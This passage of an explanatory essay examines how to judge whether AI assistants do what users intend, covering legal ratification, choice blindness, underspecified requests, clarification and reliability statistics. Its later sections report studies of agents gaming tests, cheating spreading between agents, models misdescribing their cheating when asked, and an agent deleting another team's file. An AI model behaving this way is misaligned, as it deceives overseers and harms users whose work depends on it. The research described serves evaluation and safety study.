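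Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a Mr Li, who had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion and found it in somebody else's blog post. The court held that his choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing early results, expressed his own judgment, and it awarded him 500 yuan. But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over Midjourney images of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The designer could not reproduce the images or supply records of how she had arrived at them. The two outcomes are compatible if authorship depends on evidence that a person's decisions shaped the picture. That is closer to a test of intention than the American approach is, although the Chinese courts, like the American ones, were deciding ownership rather than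 what anyone had meant.

### Ratification

Agency law deals more directly with approval after the fact. When someone acts for another person (the *principal*) without authority, the principal can later *ratify* the act. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised all along. The Restatement does not count software as an agent, so its rules apply to the lunch assistant only by analogy, but they are a careful attempt to define what later approval can and can't do.

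A principal can ratify by saying so, or by behaving in a way that makes sense only if they consent. If the user learns the new price on Wednesday and lets the caterer deliver on Friday, that may count as ratification even if the user never sends a message. The principal must accept or reject a transaction as a whole, so the user can't keep the better food and insist on the old price. Ratification can also come too late, for example if the caterer has already pulled out.

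The most important requirement is knowledge. Under the Restatement, a ratification does not bind a principal who was unaware of material facts about the original act. The price of a meal is plainly material. With outcome C, a great deal therefore depends on what the user knew when they typed "Perfect, thanks":

| What the assistant reported | What the user noticed | Has the user ratified the dearer menu? |
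|---|---|---|
| The new date only | The date | No |
| The date, the menu and the price | All of it | Yes |
| The date, the menu and the price | Only the date | Probably not, unless they chose to approve without reading |

The last row is the hard one, because a user can have the price on the screen without knowing it. A court can still infer knowledge from the circumstances, and it can also find that a principal knew they hadn't checked and went ahead anyway. Someone who says "I'm sure it's fine, just book it" has taken the risk of not knowing, while someone who skimmed the message on a train and honestly believed that only the date had changed has a better excuse. That excuse doesn't settle whether they must pay the caterer, who may have been entitled to rely on the booking.

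Approval, like intention, therefore applies to something under a particular description. The user in the last row approved "the lunch on Friday" but not "the lunch at the higher price", although both phrases describe the same booking.

Even a fully informed ratification is retroactive only in law. It changes how a court will treat the eleven o'clock booking, but not what the user had in mind at eleven. If approval proved a prior intention, the doctrine would rarely be needed, because it exists for acts that the principal had not authorised. The user who reads the price and says yes has accepted responsibility for the booking and formed an intention to keep it. Whether they wanted the better menu beforehand is a question of fact, and "Perfect, thanks" is evidence about it.

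### How well does approval reveal an earlier choice?

Approving an output afterwards may be weaker evidence that the user intended it than it looks. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University published an experiment called *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

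Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 percent of the 354 manipulated trials, or no more than 26 percent including cases in which they later said they had suspected something. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons could not have been the original ones. For example, one participant mentioned liking earrings, but the woman they had picked wore none. Johansson and Hall named the effect *choice blindness*.

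The Lund group found the effect with more than faces, which matters because two strangers can look alike and nothing depends on which one a participant prefers. In a 2010 study, 180 supermarket customers compared two jams or two teas, then tried their favourite again from a jar that secretly held the other one. They caught no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In 2012 the group gave 160 people a survey about moral principles and reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When participants read the statements back and discussed them, 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and some argued for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

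Taya and colleagues independently reproduced the effect in 2014, using faces on a computer. Fewer than half of the participants detected any switches, and only a small proportion of all switches were detected. Afterwards, participants' ratings also moved towards the faces they had been led to believe they had chosen. So in these experiments, approval seems to have helped create a new preference as well as misreporting an old one.

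These participants had no reason to expect a trick, and most assistants aren't trying to deceive anyone. Everyone in the experiments did choose a face, so the results don't show that people lack intentions. They show that a person can sincerely approve an outcome, and give reasons for it, after choosing a different one. Suppose the user wanted next Monday and the assistant booked Friday. The user might well say, "Yes, Friday, the office is quieter then." Something they did before seeing the result, such as asking a colleague to keep Monday free, would be better evidence of what they had intended.

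As a rough calculation, suppose the assistant shows each result for approval, and the user always approves A and catches a given share of the other outcomes. If they catch everything, an approved result is certain to be A. If they catch 90 percent, it is A in 94 percent of cases. If they catch only 26 percent, the highest figure from the first face experiment, it is A in 67 percent of cases, barely better than the 60 percent the assistant manages without approval. The figure for faces shouldn't be expected to apply to calendars, but approval is weaker evidence that the result is A when the user misses more of the other outcomes.

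### How carefully do users check?

Self-reports suggest that users check less when they trust the AI more. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The study can't show how many errors got through, because people can't report the mistakes they missed.

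An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users check what they approve. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Users might be approving requests without checking them, or they might be checking carefully and finding that the assistant rarely proposes anything wrong. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to plant some bad proposals and count how many users stopped them, much as Johansson and Hall did with the photographs.

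Many users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users had Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent, so they may have been watching the overall work rather than each step. But a user who isn't asked about a step hasn't approved that step. If an assistant running this way books the more expensive menu, only the permission the user gave beforehand can cover it, unless they learn the price and decide to keep the booking.

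## What did the user intend when the request left details open?

"Move Friday's team lunch to next week" leaves out the day, the menu and whether the office is willing to pay a fee. The user had a day in mind but had probably never thought about the menu or a fee. If the assistant had asked about these details, the user could have named the day but might have had to decide about the fee on the spot.

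Whether a request leaves a detail open depends on what else the assistant knows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context are not enough to determine what the agent should do. If a user asks on a Monday to move a lunch to "next Friday", the phrase could mean that week's Friday or the one after. But if the lunch is already on that week's Friday, the user can only mean the later one, and an assistant that can see the calendar doesn't need to ask.

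### Four kinds of gap

Some requests contain an ambiguous word. In "tell the team", for example, "team" could mean the eleven people the user works with or the whole department. The user usually had one group in mind when they wrote the word, so there is a fact about which one they meant. If they meant the eleven people, an assistant that emails the whole department has misunderstood the request.

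A user who sets a vague standard, such as "not too expensive", may not have intended an exact limit. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein gives the example of telling someone in a city square to "stand roughly there" while pointing. The speaker has clearly ruled out the next street but has not drawn a boundary around the spot. Wittgenstein also says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary for a word like "game", he couldn't accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one at all. Similarly, a user who asks for a lunch that is "not too expensive" may clearly accept $15 a head and clearly reject $90, with no fact about whether they meant to allow $31.

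The user may also never have considered a detail. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes this problem in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Legislators ban vehicles from a park with cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The legislators had decided that peace in the park matters more than letting motorists drive there, but not whether it matters more than children's play. Hart says their aim is indeterminate on that question until the case comes up. When they then choose, they make the aim more determinate rather than reporting a decision they had already made. The user in outcome D may be in the same position over the fee.

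Finally, the request can rest on a false assumption. Suppose the team lunch is actually on Thursday. The user still meant a particular lunch, and the assistant can probably work out which one. The user's intention is harder to determine if the assumption was their reason for asking. Someone who writes "delete this folder, it's empty" intends to delete an empty folder, and may not want it deleted if it contains a file.

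### An open choice or an unspoken intention?

One view is that a general request makes a set of outputs acceptable without making any one of them specifically intended. If the user intended to move the lunch to next week but doesn't mind which day, outcomes A and B both match, and a single draw succeeds 85 percent of the time. The user didn't specifically intend Monday or Friday, so choosing between them at random works as well as any other method.

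The opposing view is that users have tacit intentions, which narrow the set even though the user never thought about them. In an example from Wittgenstein that supports this, someone tells him, "Shew the children a game", he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order. It seems not, yet the objection is fair. The user might object to outcome C in the same way, even though they never thought about the menu, because "move the lunch" normally means that everything else stays the same. On this view the assistant should infer such limits, as an AI would if it were trying to do what its user wants in Christiano's *de dicto* sense.

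People usually voice these objections after seeing the result, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that they can sincerely misreport what they wanted earlier. A better test is what the person would have answered beforehand, and whether the wording of the question would have changed the answer. Most parents would have refused dice for their children however anyone asked. But a user might say no to "Shall I pay a fee to move the lunch?" and yes to "Shall I do what it takes to get next Friday?" If so, the user more plausibly made a decision when asked than reported an intention they already had.

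Stable answers of this kind are good evidence of a tacit intention, and an assistant that ignores that intention has misunderstood the request. Where the answers are unstable, there may be no intention to infer. The assistant can then choose or let the user choose, but it shouldn't describe its own choice as what the user meant.

### How well do models infer what users leave out?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. They did much better on format requirements, such as starting with a summary (70.7 percent), than on requirements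 that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather (22.9 percent). The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest met the most unstated requirements, so current models probably meet more.

When developers updated a model, its performance on unstated requirements was also almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20 percent as its performance on stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem either, because performance dropped by as much as 19 percent as the prompts grew longer.

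The results support the idea that models can fill gaps well, but they are weaker evidence about users' tacit intentions. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators thought it important, so a model could meet it by using the same sensible defaults for everyone, whatever a particular user wants.

For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied three junior researchers who spent two weeks putting questions from their own work to a deep research agent, an AI that searches for sources and writes a long report. When a report was unsatisfactory, the researchers rewrote the question and tried again. In 176 cases, they added information between the first question and the final one. The first question lacked limits on scope, such as a period or a population, in 45 percent of these cases, precise terminology in 37 percent, and preferences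 about the answer in 33 percent.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks and scored the reports against the original questions. With all three kinds removed, average scores fell by 26 to 65 percent, depending on the agent and the benchmark. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, the report was mostly about coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The reports' citations were about as reliable as before, so a user who checked only the sources would not have noticed that the report answered a different question.

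It is less clear that the researchers intended all the missing details from the start. They added the details after reading a report they didn't like, and Wen and colleagues note that users may not yet clearly understand what they need. Some may have forgotten to mention a limit, while others may have realised they wanted one only when they saw a report without it.

### What a request takes for granted

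Linguists and philosophers have studied false assumptions in their own right, because ordinary sentences assume so much. They call what a sentence takes for granted its *presuppositions*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "The Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago stood up and wagged his finger" presupposes that the country has exactly one prime minister. "Friday's team lunch" likewise presupposes that there is one team lunch on Friday.

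Conversation depends on what Stalnaker (2002) calls *common ground*, the background information that participants presume they share. When a speaker presupposes something new, listeners usually add it to the common ground without comment, which the philosopher David Lewis called *accommodation*. *Pragmatic Accommodation* draws on a line of psychology experiments that Elizabeth Loftus began, in which people tacitly accepted what a phrase presupposed even when it was false, and sometimes went on believing it.

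That habit is risky in an assistant that can delete things. But an assistant can often check a presupposition against records, which a listener in conversation usually can't do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, use this to propose a rule they call the Look-or-Ask standard. An agent may act only if each claim behind the act meets at least one of three conditions:

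- The agent has seen that the claim holds.
- The agent has asked the user about it, and the user's answer supports the act or explicitly authorises it anyway.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while the act can still be undone.

In symbols, each claim φ must satisfy

σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D

where σ is the set of situations that fit everything the agent has observed, and φ stands for the situations in which the claim is true. Q contains the claims the agent has raised with the user, V those the user has settled in favour of the act, and D those the agent has disclosed in time.

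Suppose a user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The claim is that exactly one reservation fits. If a search that lists every match returns one reservation, every situation in σ has one, and the agent may cancel it. If the search shows reservation FR-5113 but reports two matches in total, every situation in σ has two, so the claim is false. The agent can ask which one the user means, either straight away or after opening the second reservation to see how the two differ. If cancellations were reversible, it could also cancel one and immediately tell the user about the other.

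When a search returns only the first match and doesn't count the rest, the result doesn't show whether there is one reservation or several. Zhao and colleagues prove that any agent, however cautious or random, will act without asking just as often when there are two reservations as when there is one, if everything it can look up is the same in both cases. A warning in its instructions can make it do this less often, but only by the same amount in both cases.

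The standard works best for claims about which record the user means or what it contains. It is harder to apply to the day of the lunch, because "next week" does not presuppose a particular day. We could count "the user would accept Monday" as one of the claims behind the act, but then the agent would also have to check that the user would accept the time, the room and the wording of the invitation.

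### What agents did with a second reservation

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests of this kind, such as cancelling a reservation, and varied what the search returned. Each agent's standing instructions gave only its role, and the action it could take was irreversible. The table shows how often the agents acted.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
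|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(One of the earlier agents didn't run the test with the note.)

Most of the earlier agents could report how many records matched when the researchers asked them separately, but most of those agents still acted on the one record they could see in at least a quarter of runs. If the two reservations are equally likely to come first, about half of those cancellations would match what the user wanted, but only by luck.

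Agents rarely acted in runs where they opened the second record, but they acted in about three quarters of the other runs. That comparison alone doesn't show that opening the record prevented the mistake, since a more careful agent might both open it and hold back. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8 to 95 percent, and the share in which it acted fell from 95 to 3 percent. It still nearly always acted when there was only one match.

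The three newer models always opened a second record when the search count included one, but if a second record existed and nothing signalled it, they acted almost as often as when there was only one. The search tool's description gave them no reason to think the list was incomplete, so it would be unfair to call this careless. They were also cautious when there was only one record but a note warned that others might match, so they acted in only 4 to 13 percent of those runs.

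Telling agents to be careful had a similar drawback. The researchers added an instruction not to act if the user's description fitted several records or if a record contradicted the user. When the count was two, the earlier agents' rate of acting fell from 54 to 9 percent. But only seven of the 36 became properly selective, while 16 mostly stopped acting even when one record matched. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found a related problem in question answering, where weak checking of presuppositions made general performance worse.

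Users can sometimes help by stating their assumptions. In another set of tasks, the user asked an agent to delete a folder that contained one file, or made a similar request. Among the 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the record really was empty, the average rate of acting was 67 percent when the user gave no reason and 28 percent when the user added "It is empty", a false statement that the agents could check against the folder's record. But when the user said "There is only one" about the reservations and the search counted two, the rate of acting rose from 65 to 78 percent among the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single match. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents checked claims about the record they were going to change, but accepted claims about other records without checking them.

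The agents rarely told the user about the second record. Thirteen earlier agents also ran a version with an undo tool, and some of them acted more often as a result. An undo tool is of little use if the user doesn't know there is anything to undo, but 11 of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two disclosed the second record in no more than half of those runs.

### A customer with the same name

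The researchers also tested the problem in tau-bench, a standard benchmark in which agents handle customers' retail orders. Its tool for finding a customer by name and postal code returns only the first match. This causes no trouble in the original tasks because no two customers share both. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code to 87 tasks and ran them with 13 earlier agents. The table shows the results when the simulated user knew their street address.

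| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the other customer first | 26% | 92% | 12% |
| Lists every match | 4% | 30% | 55% |
| Lists every match, with streets partly masked | 1% | 8% | 65% |
| Returns an account only if the street matches | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The agents completed 66 percent of the tasks when only one customer had that name. Two of the newer models, which ran 40 of the tasks, also changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations when the original lookup returned the other customer first. Listing both accounts prevented most of these errors but showed the agent the other customer's details, which it often repeated to the user. Masking the streets reduced this, but agents then read out the choices and named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations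 where this could happen.

The street check avoids both kinds of harm because the agent never receives the other account. When the user is truthful and knows the address, this design guarantees the zeros, so the main finding is that the tasks became no harder to complete. A stranger who knew the address could still get into the account, so a real shop would also need to confirm who the customer is. In the lunch example, the equivalent would be a booking system that refused to change a lunch until the assistant supplied both the team's name and the original date.

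It is uncertain how often this happens outside a benchmark. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools. They found that about two in five of the non-benchmark tools that cap their results don't indicate that more exist. But nearly all of these return at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would normally both appear.

### When is it worth asking?

The Look-or-Ask standard requires an agent to look or ask no matter how unlikely a second match is. An older approach, which Christiano's aligned AI would follow, weighs the value of each question against the trouble of asking it. The older approach suits the lunch request better because that request leaves so many small details open.

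Let L be the cost to the user of getting the wrong day and c the cost of interrupting them. If the assistant doesn't ask, this user gets Monday 25 percent of the time, at an average cost of 0.25L. If it does ask, and the answer settles the matter, the cost is c. Asking pays when

0.25L > c

or in other words, when a wrong day would cost more than four times as much as the interruption.

Suppose the user needs one minute to answer the question, and a wrong day makes each of the eleven colleagues spend two minutes on extra messages. The average loss from not asking is a quarter of 22 minutes, or 5.5 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the user would see the mistake and fix it in two minutes before any colleague noticed, the average loss is half a minute, and the assistant should go ahead and report the new date. Irreversible mistakes raise L, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM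 Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that agents can make such mistakes by acting too early on a vague instruction.

The more expensive menu has a probability of 10 percent, so a separate question about it is worth asking only if the upgrade would be more than 10 times as bad for the user as the interruption. The fee has a probability of 5 percent, so it would have to be more than 20 times as bad. A single message proposing next Friday with the same menu and no fee would cover all three details in one interruption. Questions about details the user has never considered may take longer to answer, since the user has to decide and not just remember.

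But the assistant doesn't know that this user means Friday. Suppose nine in ten users who send these words mean Friday and the rest mean Monday. The assistant chooses Friday in 75 percent of runs whatever the user means, because outcomes C and D are also on next Friday. It gets the day wrong for 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 30 percent of users. An assistant that always chose Friday would get it wrong for only 10 percent, so asking would be worthwhile only if a wrong day were more than 10 times as bad as the interruption. Much of the benefit of asking in the first case comes from correcting for the random draw, and the assistant could get that benefit without asking if it looked at past lunches and chose the most likely day.

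Many agents rarely ask for clarification. When Wen and colleagues removed all three kinds of information, GPT-5.4 asked the user in 13 to 18 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark, and two smaller research agents asked in 2 percent or fewer. More often, agents stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing that information was missing. In three of four comparisons, quality fell more when agents stated an assumption than when they showed no sign of noticing, perhaps because they noticed missing information mainly when the omission was serious.

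Instructing models to ask doesn't work well either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead train models with two rewards, one based on whether the request really was ambiguous and the other on how much more probable the user's reply makes the correct answer. In tests on software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or declined as agents asked more questions, while the burden on users grew.

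Asking the user helps only if the answer can show which possibility they meant. In the retail test, the two newer models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not have identified the right account, and none followed an answer that did.

An assistant also has to notice that a request is unclear before it can ask about it. Some tools sample several outputs and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the request is unclear. Richter and Papadakis (2026) show in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that the outputs can all agree on the same wrong reading. One programming task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests showed that the task's author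 wanted the largest whole number. Across three coding models, this kind of agreement affected about 3 percent of tasks in one benchmark, 11 percent in another and 32 percent in a third. When the researchers made the task descriptions in the second benchmark less clear, the rate rose to over 50 percent.

The lunch assistant's sampled outputs give different days, so a tool of this kind could detect that the request left the day open. It would miss this if the assistant always chose Monday.

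## How many runs does it take to show that an assistant does what users intend?

If a user sends the lunch request once and gets next Friday, that is weak evidence that the assistant handles such requests well. Suppose the user thinks the assistant's success rate on this request is equally likely to be 60 percent or 99 percent. After one success, the probability that the rate is 99 percent rises only from 50 to 62 percent, because an assistant with a 60 percent rate would usually have succeeded too. After eight successes in a row, that probability reaches 98 percent.

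### Two ways of counting successes

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If only outcome A counts as a success, p is 0.6, and the same assistant has a pass@8 of 99.9 percent and a pass^8 of 1.7 percent.

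Pass@k came from tests of code-writing models, where a programmer can try several programs and keep one that works. It is the success rate of best-of-n when the chooser always picks a good output if there is one, so it overstates what users get when nobody is choosing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same good result every time.

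A tester has to estimate both from a limited number of runs. With c successes in n runs, the usual estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass^k ≈ (c choose k) / (n choose k)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k observed runs that contain at least one success. The second gives the share of those groups in which every run succeeded.

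These estimates are right on average but can be far off in a single test, especially when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials is all successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2 percent. *AgentWorld* reads this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but the estimate is too imprecise for that. Nine successes would have raised it to 20 percent, and ten to 100 percent. An agent that really succeeded 80 percent of the time would satisfy eight users in a row about 17 percent of the time.

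### What benchmarks report

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. It criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, too often from a single run, and for rarely giving the number of runs.

Even an accurate pass@1 doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose one agent always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, while another succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 60 percent, but pass^8 is 60 percent for the first and 1.7 percent for the second. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second could fail on any of them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows this difference by sorting tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none.

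In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of their tasks and had a pass^8 below 25 percent on the retail ones. Models have become much more capable since, but in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found only small improvements in reliability among 15 models released over 24 months. One of their twelve reliability measures, which are separate from accuracy, is outcome consistency. It equals (2p − 1)² for each task, so it is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The lunch assistant would score 0.04, while an assistant that always booked the wrong day would score 1.

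Results from October 2026 show both patterns in newer agents. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. On the "C-stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it never got a task right on one attempt and wrong on another. On the "B-divert" tasks, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents and at most 11 percent for the other two. The same failures tended to recur, so more attempts would not have helped much.

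### Failures that have not happened yet

A tester who runs the lunch request eight times has a 66 percent chance of never seeing outcome D, the cancellation with a fee, because 0.95⁸ is 0.66. The tester would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

The same arithmetic shows how much a clean record proves. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

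f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95 percent describes how the method performs over many tests. If the true failure rate were above 3 percent, fewer than one test in 20 would get through 100 runs without a failure. A single failure in 100 runs would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to 4.7 percent. If an office sends its assistant 1,000 requests a month, 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with about 30 failures a month.

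The formula assumes that runs are independent, which they may not be if agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In one, Vaid told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With an empty shared record, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the rest. A hundred runs by agents that share notes may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred runs by agents that work alone.

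Running the lunch request 100 times also gives evidence only about that request. Running 100 different requests once each gives a better idea of the assistant's overall failure rate, but it can't show which requests fail half the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests doing more runs where results vary or mistakes do more harm, and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Otherwise a tester could stop as soon as the numbers looked good.

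### Published rates of unwanted conduct

Some organisations now publish per-run rates of agent misbehaviour. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. Its measures include the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures in the table come from the tracker, some directly and some as reported in Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

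| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one case that counted as cheating, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval for the cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, but models with similar scores could easily change order if the test were repeated.

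These rates don't measure how often an agent does what its user intended. An assistant that honestly misread "next week" and booked Monday would not be cheating, so it could have a cheating rate of zero and still fail a quarter of its users. Gray Swan's researchers also wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from real requests, so 0.8 percent doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat on one in 125 of a particular user's tasks. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges this limit in the company's own work, explaining that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests people designed.

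The wording of the prompt can change the rate too. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security firm Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs under the ordinary instructions and in 8.5 percent under the strictest, which listed the banned behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one per combination of model, challenge and instructions, which is enough to show a large average effect but not to estimate how often one model cheats on one challenge.

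The measured rate also depends on what the tester can detect. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, says its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

User complaints can reveal kinds of failure that testers didn't think of, but they can't show how often assistants fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. Nobody knows how many runs produced those reports, and people rarely post about runs that went well.

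### Who decides whether an output matches?

Every success rate depends on a judgment of what counts as success. In Yao and colleagues' tau-bench, a language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final state of the shop's database with a goal state. According to *Counsel* (2026), people wrote the goal states for the 115 retail tasks in advance. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but *MUA-RL* (2025) notes that the instructions are written to have a single correct outcome. The benchmark therefore leaves out requests like the lunch one, where the user may accept several results or may not have decided what they want.

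A fixed goal can also differ from what the user would accept. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the user.

Simulated customers don't behave quite like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably than people did. In the lunch example, a simulator might mention Friday without being asked, so the test would never show what the assistant does with "next week". *UserProxyBench* (2026) also found simulators giving information too early, including one that gave a phone number before the agent asked for it. The most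 common kind of failure hardly affected the agent's score, so a tester who looked only at scores would miss it.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English.

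Simulated users may be better at ranking assistants than at measuring how often each one succeeds. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated users and people ranked assistants similarly, though only for mathematics tutoring and document writing.

When the judge is another model, false alarms can matter as much as missed cases. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which models caught about 98 percent of cheating in agents' logs but raised about three false alarms for every two real catches. If a judge wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest runs, an agent that never cheats would appear to cheat 2 percent of the time, a higher rate than that of the best models in Gray Swan's table. People can check the flagged runs, but Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection can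 also be unreliable. His solution is to plant shortcuts in the tasks and have a program detect when an agent takes one.

Asking an agent whether it did what the user intended is no substitute for testing it. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models that AISI tested cheated, but when asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

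A user's verdict, after seeing an output, on whether it is what they intended isn't fully reliable either. In the choice blindness experiments, people sincerely explained why they had chosen faces they had actually rejected.

### Varying the wish

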